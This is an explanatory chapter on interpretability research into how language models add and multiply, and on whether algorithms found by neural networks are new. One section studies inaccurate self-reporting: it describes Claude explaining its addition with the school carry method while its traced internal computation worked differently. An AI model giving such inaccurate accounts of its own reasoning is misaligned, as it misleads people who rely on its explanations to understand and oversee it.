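Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) provided the first detailed evidence in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. They further trained GPT-2-XL, an older 48-layer language model, on sums of two numbers up to 260. It then got 99.7% of held-out sums right.

Applying the model's output matrix after every layer, instead of only after the last, gives a provisional answer at each stage of the calculation. Between layers 20 and 30, this answer was usually wrong but often within 10 of the right one, so the model seems to estimate the sum first and refine it later.

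The contributions of individual layers are consistent with this. For 15 + 93 = 108, some layers raised the logits of all numbers close to 108. Others raised the logits of evenly spaced numbers across the whole range, such as all the even numbers in one MLP layer and numbers with the right last digit in another. A Fourier transform of these logits showed slow waves, which give the rough size of the answer, and a few strong fast waves with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

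As in modular addition, long-period waves barely separate neighbouring answers. A wave of period 520 that peaks at 108 is less than 0.0001 lower at 109, while a wave of period 2 that peaks at 108 is at its lowest at 109.

Zhou and colleagues then removed either the slow or the fast waves from the outputs of the attention layers, the MLP layers or both. They counted a wave as slow if its period was longer than about 10.4. The table shows the resulting accuracy.

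| Waves removed | From attention | From MLP layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Removing the slow waves from the MLP layers made answers wrong by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100, but the last digit was still right. Removing the fast waves from attention caused errors smaller than 6. This suggests that the MLP layers mainly supply the approximate size of the answer, while attention mainly supplies the last digit. The division isn't strict, because removing the fast waves from both did much more damage than removing them from attention alone.

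### Why errors are often multiples of 10

Waves of period 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 have the same values at 98, 108 and 118. Only the waves with longer periods have different values at these numbers, so an error in the rough size of the answer makes it wrong by a multiple of 10. When Zhou and colleagues gave other models a few worked examples and then tested them on sums, 93% of GPT-J's errors and 73% of Phi-2's were multiples of 10. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which needed no examples, the figure was 100%.

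The researchers couldn't look inside GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and these errors alone are weak evidence that the models use waves to add, because people who forget a carry on paper also get an answer that is wrong by 10.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested whether forgotten carries explain GPT-J's addition errors. Of the model's wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. If forgotten carries caused the low answers, they should occur mostly when the last digits add up to 10 or more, but they were no more common in those problems. Kantamneni and Tegmark instead attribute the errors to the last stage, in which the model turns its internal representation of the sum into logits. These logits rise and fall with a period of 10 and also tend to be higher for smaller numbers, which would explain why low answers are more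 common.

Longer numbers may produce different errors. Bolton and colleagues describe work by Wen and colleagues on adding numbers with, for example, ten digits, where wrong answers tend to be off by one because noise pushes a carry signal across a digit boundary.

### What pretraining contributes

Pretraining, or training on ordinary text, gives the model much of what it needs to add before it is trained on addition. Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on addition alone, starting from random weights. This model reached only 94.4% accuracy, its answers were often off by one, and it had no strong high-frequency waves.

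The useful part of pretraining was the number embeddings. GPT-2-small, which has 12 layers, reached 54% accuracy when trained on addition from scratch. It reached 100% with all five random seeds when it was given a pretrained model's number embeddings, which were kept fixed, even though all its other weights started out random.

Pretrained embeddings contain waves of period 2, 5 and 10, in newer models as well as older ones. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found these waves in Llama-4, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS, and in language models that aren't transformers. But they also found the same waves in a plain count of how often each number appears in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often. A strong wave in an embedding therefore doesn't show that a model has learned anything useful for arithmetic.

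Fu and colleagues added a stricter test, which checks whether a number's last digit can be determined from weighted sums of its embedding. They trained several models with about 300 million weights on the same text and scored them on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. A transformer scored 85, while an LSTM scored close to 0 even though the LSTM's wave of period 10 was stronger. The LSTM's embeddings of numbers with the same last digit differed so much that the groups for different digits overlapped.

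They then changed the training text to see what the transformer had learned from. When they replaced the numbers in each passage with numbers from another passage, the score fell from 85 to 29. When they drew every number at random, preserving only how often each number appeared overall, the score fell to chance. The waves still appeared after both changes. Models apparently learn the useful structure from the words and other numbers around a number, while how often each number appears is enough to produce the waves.

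Published models with 124 million to 671 billion weights passed the stricter test almost perfectly. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025), a separate study, also found wave-like representations in six models from three families when numbers appeared in ordinary sentences.

Fu and colleagues' results may also explain why GPT-2-XL learned no fast waves when trained on addition alone. They trained transformers from scratch to add numbers of up to nine digits, split into three-digit tokens. Apart from a carry, each token of the answer is then a sum modulo 1,000. These networks learned to separate numbers by their remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. When every number and answer fitted into one token, as in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the task involved no modular addition and the networks didn't reliably learn this structure.

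### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark combined the slow and fast waves into a single description. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which these models answered with 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% accuracy. In their account, a model represents a number a by nine values, the number itself and a cosine and sine for each of four periods T:

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

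A matrix spreads these nine values over the model's much longer internal list of numbers. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, like a spiral staircase, so they call a line combined with four circles a generalised helix.

To add two numbers, the model would add their positions along the line and their angles on each circle. For 36 + 59, this gives:

| Part of the helix | 36 | 59 | Sum | Meaning |
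|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 36 | 59 | 95 | size |
| Circle of period 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | last two digits are 95 |
| Circle of period 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | last digit is 5 |
| Circle of period 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | multiple of 5 |
| Circle of period 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |

The line alone would be enough if it were perfectly precise. If noise shifts the estimated size to 92, the model can still find the answer, because 95 is the closest number that ends in 5. The estimate only has to be within 5 of the true sum. Neighbouring numbers are 36° apart on the circle of period 10, so a little noise there does no harm. The calculation also needs no separate carry. The last digits 6 and 9 add up to more than a full turn of the circle, and the size of the sum already includes the extra ten.

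Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line very closely to GPT-J's number representations and tested how accurately they could add numbers using only that line. For sums below 100, this method was less than 20% accurate, while GPT-J was more than 80% accurate.

The strongest evidence comes from copying values between problems, as in the tests of carries in multiplication. If the values for 36 replace those for 12 in 12 + 59, the logit of 95 should rise. Kantamneni and Tegmark measured this rise in GPT-J over 100 pairs of problems, first with the complete values and then with simplified versions. The table shows the result for each version at its best layer.

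| Values copied | Rise in the logit of the new answer |
|---|---|
| Complete | 8.34 |
| Line and four circles | 7.21 |
| Four circles only | 6.83 |
| The nine directions in which the values vary most | 6.13 |
| A polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix reproduces 86% of the full effect, and most of that comes from the circles. When the researchers shuffled the order of the numbers before fitting, the resulting helix had no effect, so the formula's success isn't just due to its flexibility. Removing the helix from the values for a did about as much harm as removing the values altogether.

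The helix is a less complete description of how the model represents numbers for other tasks. When GPT-J multiplied a number by 1.5, the helix raised the logit by 5.16, compared with 6.65 for the nine directions of greatest variation, so the model must represent something else about numbers that this task uses.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced the calculation through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits. When they replaced the inputs of the most important neurons with fitted lines and waves, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs.

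Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that language models use the Clock algorithm, but they couldn't isolate the step that turns the helices for a and b into one for a + b. The circles before and after this step would also fit the Pizza algorithm. The helix for a + b explained less in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models, although Llama was by far the most accurate. They think Llama probably uses a modified method.

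### A bag of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) gives a rival account based on individual neurons. It covers the four basic operations in Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. In Llama-3-8B, 200 neurons in each of the later MLP layers, about 1.5% of the total, were enough to account for most of the model's performance.

Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. For 226 − 68 = 158, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the result leaves a certain remainder after division by a particular number. Each neuron raises the logit of 158 only a little, but together they make it the highest. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics, and argue that the model uses neither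 a single algorithm nor a list of memorised answers.

They sorted the neurons by pattern with an automatic procedure that required an overlap of at least 60% between the problems that activate a neuron most and the problems that fit the pattern. This classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. They then tested the classification by setting neurons to zero:

- When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on problems that fit the pattern fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%. It fell less on other problems.
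- When they instead chose the neurons whose patterns fit a particular problem, accuracy fell much further than when they switched off the same number of neurons with other patterns. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

The team also compared 50 correct answers with 50 wrong ones. The wrong ones had more matching neurons on average, but these neurons raised the logit of the right answer slightly less in total.

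Saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from different stages of training showed no sign of grokking. The neurons that the final model uses for arithmetic took on their roles gradually, and they already accounted for most of the arithmetic performance of the earliest copy that could do arithmetic well. Fu and colleagues likewise found that number representations develop smoothly during pretraining.

These experiments are good evidence that the neurons matter for the problems they respond to, but weaker evidence that no algorithm is present, because the ablations would have much the same effect if these neurons together made up an algorithm.

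### One mechanism at two levels

Some of the disagreement may come from looking at the same neurons in different ways. Suppose a neuron receives a wave of period 10 that peaks when a + b ends in 5, and responds only when the wave is above 0.9. The wave reaches only 0.81 for sums ending in 4 or 6, so the neuron responds exactly when the sum ends in 5. Nikankin and colleagues would classify it as a remainder heuristic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe it as reading the helix. If the wave instead has period 100 and peaks at 65, the neuron responds to sums from 58 to 72 with the same threshold. This looks like a range heuristic, though the neuron would also respond to sums from 158 to 172.

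Nikankin and colleagues accept that some of the heuristics they describe rely on Fourier features, but consider these features only part of the mechanism. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) treats the two accounts as opposed, while *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) interprets both as finding that numbers lie on several circles at once.

The closest evidence comes from *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), which found 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that help compute sums. Switching them off reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other MLP neurons in that layer reduced it only to 86%.

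Each of the 28 neurons responds periodically to the sum, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and affects the model's representation of the sum on the circle with the same period. Individually, the neurons look like heuristics. Two of them respond to whether the sum is odd or even, and switching off these two moved probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity. But when the researchers added up the outputs of all the neurons with the same period, the total gave the position of the correct sum on that circle. Single neurons in the modular-addition networks also gave only rough signals, but together they produced an accurate wave.

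This suggests that both accounts can be right about the same neurons. It doesn't show how far the accounts agree, because Feucht and colleagues selected neurons that write to the part of the model's values that carries the sum. Nikankin and colleagues classified 3,200 neurons per operation, and some respond to patterns that don't correspond to a single wave, such as two equal inputs. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds in Llama-3-8B. A neuron for the units digit could come from a wave of period 10, but a neuron for a particular tens digit would need a combination of waves.

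In their main experiment, Feucht and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model computes 6 + 8 = 14 with the same neurons it uses for ordinary addition, and only later converts 14 into February. Although it represents the months on a circle, it does not add angles on that circle, which is an important difference from the small networks. When the researchers copied the internal sum from such a question into an ordinary addition problem, the model usually answered 14, or sometimes 114, which has the same position as 14 on every circle whose period divides 100.

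The conversion to a month seems to be the weaker step. For questions the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October (a sum of 30), the copied values still gave the correct sum in 63% of tests.

The same neurons also appear to serve different ways of writing a problem. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) compared equations, word problems and Python code in three Llama-3 models, and found a small group of important neurons common to all three formats. When a model solved a problem in one format but not in another, copying these neurons' activity from the successful attempt corrected more than 97% of addition and subtraction failures. However, the copied activity comes from late layers and may already contain the answer, so the result shows that the neurons can deliver an answer in any format without explaining why they initially failed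 to.

### Claude's calculation and its explanation

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar combination of rough size and last digit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They traced how the model's features, internal signals that each respond to a recognisable pattern, influence one another.

Researchers found that a large language model adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the sum. The other works out the last digit, using a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that makes answers ending in 5 more likely. Any ten consecutive numbers include only one that ends in 5, so a rough estimate and the last digit are enough to find 95.

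Lindsey and colleagues compare features like this one to entries in a lookup table. Only 100 entries are needed to cover every pair of last digits, so the table also works for sums that weren't in the model's training data, like Shintani's program that stored digit-and-carry cases. A feature for one pair of digits is compatible with the helix, since it could respond to one combination of positions on the circle of period 10.

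When the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. That method works, but it doesn't match the paths they had traced. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own way of calculating. The researchers traced only part of the model's activity, so something like a carry could also play a role. Still, Claude gave its explanation after the answer and could have given the same one whatever method it had used.

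## Whether the learned algorithms are new

Nobody taught Claude to add 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, but the idea is familiar to anyone who checks a sum by estimating its size and adding the last digits. When people say that a network has discovered a new algorithm, they can mean three things:

- Nobody gave the procedure to the network.
- Nobody had described the procedure before.
- The procedure beats known methods, for example by taking fewer steps.

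Quanta Magazine introduced its article on grokking by saying that neural networks "discover novel solutions to problems". In the first sense, this is true of Nanda and colleagues' networks and the Neural GPU, because they trained only on problems and answers. It isn't true of Wei's addition network, which trained on the correct result of every step. Bai and colleagues' successful multiplication network falls in between, since its training examples included written steps that the team gradually removed.

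### The older mathematics of waves

The Clock algorithm adds numbers by adding angles, and the mathematics behind it is much older than neural networks. A character of a ring of p numbers is a function that turns addition into multiplication. The characters are

χ_k(x) = cos(w_k x) + i sin(w_k x)

where i is the square root of −1, and they satisfy

χ_k(a + b) = χ_k(a) × χ_k(b)

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives the two angle-sum identities that the Clock algorithm uses. Dirichlet used functions of this kind in an 1837 proof about prime numbers. In the 1890s Frobenius extended the theory to groups in which the order of combining elements matters. The trace that Chughtai and colleagues' algorithm uses as its score is a character in Frobenius's sense.

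The whole algorithm, including the scoring of candidates, follows from the convolution theorem. The convolution of two lists f and g on a ring is

(f ∗ g)(c) = Σ f(x) g(c − x), for x = 0 to p − 1

If f is the one-hot list for a and g the one-hot list for b, the only non-zero term is the one with x = a and c − x = b. The result is the one-hot list for a + b, so modular addition is a convolution. The theorem states that we can also compute a convolution by taking the Fourier transform of both lists, multiplying the results frequency by frequency, and transforming back. For one-hot lists, this gives candidate c the value

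(1/p) × (1 + 2 Σ cos(w_k(a + b − c))), for k = 1 to (p − 1)/2

which is 1 for the right answer and 0 for every other. Apart from the scale and a constant, this is the Clock logit with every frequency at equal strength.

Unlike the textbook recipe, many trained networks keep only a few frequencies, but this too has a precedent. Suppose we join each of p points on a ring to the points at randomly chosen distances from it. Alon and Roichman proved in 1994, for groups in general, that a random walk along these links spreads quickly if the number of distances is proportional to the logarithm of p. On a ring, the speed depends on how close the average of cos(w_k x) over the chosen distances k comes to 1 for any x other than 0. The Clock margin depends on the same average, with frequencies in place of distances, so McCracken and colleagues' logarithmic count closely parallels this older theorem.

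Nanda and colleagues discovered that a trained network uses the mathematics of the Clock algorithm, which nobody had expected. The algorithm is new only in that sense. Nanda told Quanta that the method makes sense for something built out of linear algebra, even if it seems strange to people.

### The Pizza algorithm and the price of an addition

Zhong and colleagues call the Clock algorithm "familiar" and the Pizza algorithm "previously undescribed". Its ingredients are not new. The formula for the midpoint comes from a standard trigonometric identity,

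cos A + cos B = 2 cos((A − B)/2) cos((A + B)/2)

and its counterpart for sines. The complete recipe may well be new, though it is hard to prove that nobody ever wrote it down. People had little reason to look for it, because it fails on opposite points and takes far more work than ordinary addition. It makes sense only for a device that finds absolute values easy and multiplication hard, as a ReLU layer does. If McCracken and colleagues are right that both algorithms are versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, the Pizza algorithm is less original still.

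Neither algorithm is new in the third sense. An ordinary program adds modulo 113 by adding the two numbers and subtracting 113 if the result is 113 or more. An idealised Clock algorithm with five frequencies needs 1,150 multiplications, not counting computing the sines and cosines. It uses four per frequency to combine the angles and two more per frequency for each of the 113 candidate answers. Nanda and colleagues' network performs more than 200,000 multiplications.

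The gap widens as the modulus grows, because the network has to score every possible answer. With a modulus of 1,000,000 and 12 frequencies, the idealised algorithm needs about 24 million multiplications, while the ordinary program needs only an addition, a comparison and perhaps a subtraction, on 20-bit numbers. The Pizza algorithm needs almost as much computation as the idealised one. It takes four absolute values per frequency instead of the four multiplications that combine the angles, but the scoring is the same.

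### The Neural GPU against known ways to multiply

The Neural GPU's amount of computation was also fixed before training, since it makes 8n² cell updates for n input symbols whatever its weights. For two 2,000-bit numbers, it makes 128 million updates. Each update involves about 15,600 multiplications, because three convolutions each compute 24 values, and each value is computed from 216 numbers.

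The school method also needs work proportional to the square of the length, but far less of it. According to *Machine-Verifying Toom-Cook Multiplication with Integer Evaluation Points* (2026), the mathematician Kolmogorov conjectured that no method could improve on this quadratic growth. Karatsuba refuted him in 1962. To multiply 12 by 34, his method computes

- 1 × 3 = 3
- 2 × 4 = 8
- (1 + 2) × (3 + 4) = 21

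The middle column is 21 − 3 − 8 = 10, and the answer is 300 + 100 + 8 = 408. This takes three multiplications, where the school method takes four. We can split long numbers in half and apply the same trick to the smaller multiplications, over and over.

| Method | Growth with length d | Multiplications for 2,000-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Neural GPU | d² | about 2 trillion, of weights by cell values |
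| School method | d² | 4 million, of single bits |
| Karatsuba | d^1.585 | roughly 177,000, of single bits |

(The last figure rounds the length up to 2,048 bits, and the table leaves out additions.)

The Neural GPU uses a lot of computation even compared with other machines built from identical cells. To multiply the same numbers, Atrubin's design needs only about 4 million updates of much simpler cells.

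Later methods take time that grows more slowly with d than Karatsuba's. Schönhage and Strassen used the fast Fourier transform to reduce the time to the order of d log d log log d, and Harvey and van der Hoeven reached d log d. These methods rely on the same theorem as the Clock algorithm, because the column totals of a written multiplication, before carrying, are a convolution of the two lists of digits. In October 2026 OpenAI released a claimed proof that the time can go below d log d. The blog post *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) describes that improvement as asymptotic rather than practical, meaning that it concerns how the time grows as the numbers get ever longer.

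*Machine-Verifying Toom-Cook Multiplication* cites no general proof that rules out a linear-time method. The Neural GPU could in principle contain an efficient procedure that leaves most of its cells idle, but the procedure wouldn't save any work until someone extracted it. Nobody has worked out what procedure the Neural GPU uses, so we don't know whether it is new in the second sense.

### Systems that write their algorithms down

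Some neural systems search for algorithms and output them as formulas or code. Their best-known results are for multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The textbook method takes 64 multiplications to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices. Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice reduces the 4 × 4 case to 49.

In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to search for better formulas. It found one with 47 multiplications that works when all arithmetic is modulo 2. In 2025 DeepMind followed with AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to propose changes to programs and automatic tests to decide which to keep. Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* reports that AlphaEvolve found a formula with 48 multiplications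 for 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers.

Anyone can check such a formula without knowing how the system found it, by counting the 48 products and expanding them to see whether they combine to give all 16 entries of the answer. If the formula uses fewer products than any published one for the same problem, it must also be new to the literature, so here novelty in the third sense implies novelty in the second.

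The comparison depends on the exact problem. Winograd published a method in 1968 that also needs only 48 multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices, but it assumes that xy equals yx. This is true of numbers but not of matrices in general, so his method doesn't work on a large matrix divided into blocks. AlphaEvolve's formula doesn't need the assumption. Applied recursively to blocks, it multiplies n × n matrices with about n^2.79 multiplications, compared with n^2.81 for Strassen's.

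Mathematicians had already proved much lower exponents than 2.79, though for impractical methods. In August 2026, *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* lowered the bound slightly, to 2.371177, using an optimisation program that AlphaEvolve helped to design. Two months later, OpenAI published an unnamed internal model's proof that the exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25.

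Other mathematicians could use this proof immediately. By 9 November, *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) had simplified it, extended it from complex numbers to every field (a number system in which we can add, subtract, multiply and divide), and provided a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The paper lists seven other works that simplify or extend the result. OpenAI's original argument showed that fast algorithms exist but did not construct one. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) supplied an explicit algorithm whose exponent can be made as close to 9/4 as one likes.

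Written output still needs checking. OpenAI's October release contained 722 manuscripts, and *New Math from OpenAI* reports that three were withdrawn from a group without Lean proofs. A claim that no faster algorithm exists is also harder to check than a formula. In November OpenAI claimed that the best possible exponent is 9/4, which contradicts the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun's claim, noted by Kasanmascheff, that it is 2.

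### Reading a new procedure out of weights

The systems that produced these results are also neural networks, and nobody has worked out how they found the algorithms. Readers can still judge the algorithms because they are written out. A modular-addition network or a Neural GPU gives only answers, which show that some procedure works but not what it is.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes two ways to find the procedure a network has learned. Researchers can divide the network into components and work out what each one does, or they can start from a concept the network might use and look for components that match it. The second approach favours procedures people already know. A Fourier transform of the weights makes waves easy to see, but a procedure based on another structure might look like noise in the transform.

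Swaroop's idealised copies have a similar limitation. He applied his method to random weights and concluded that it doesn't create the structure by itself. But the method replaces every neuron's weights with waves, so it could not have revealed an algorithm that doesn't use waves.

A brief search of papers published since 2025 found no case of researchers extracting a previously unknown arithmetic procedure from trained weights and then using it, but such a case may exist.

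The closest example found comes from numerical linear algebra. In *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with a simplified form of attention to fill in the missing corner of a matrix. They then grouped similar weights and dropped the small ones, checking that the network still worked. In the simplest setting, the remaining weights formed nearly diagonal matrices, described by three numbers per layer. These weights amount to a short update rule, which the team named EAGLE. At every layer, the average squared difference between EAGLE's results and the network's values was below 0.0006.

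Lutz and colleagues then ran EAGLE as a separate program on much larger matrices. On a difficult class of problems, it needed about a hundredth as many iterations as the conjugate gradient method, a standard technique. But each EAGLE iteration takes roughly n times as much work on an n × n matrix, so EAGLE does more work overall on the 240 × 240 matrices used in most of the tests. It looks more useful when the data are spread over several computers and communication is the bottleneck. In that setting, gradient descent needed 10 to 100 times as many rounds of communication as EAGLE.

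EAGLE is only partly new, because von Oswald and colleagues had found the same rule in transformers in 2023 for the case where a single number is missing. It also resembles the Newton–Schulz method for inverting matrices, which dates from 1933. Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024) make a stronger claim to novelty in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*. In transformers trained on noisy regression problems, they found a method that adjusts its steps to the amount of noise. They call it a novel approach and report that it matched or beat many reasonable alternatives.

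Both teams studied transformers with simplified attention, which makes the weights easier to turn into equations. *Weights to Code* (2026) goes further and uses a transformer designed so that researchers can extract readable programs from it. Papazov and colleagues also extracted programs from their arithmetic networks, but those networks had trained on records of a known method, so there was no unknown algorithm to find.

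Ordinary modular-addition networks may still use unfamiliar algorithms. According to Quanta, Zhong and colleagues could identify only about 40% of the algorithms in their networks, all of them varieties of Clock or Pizza. The rest could be unknown algorithms, or known ones in a form that the team's tests did not detect.
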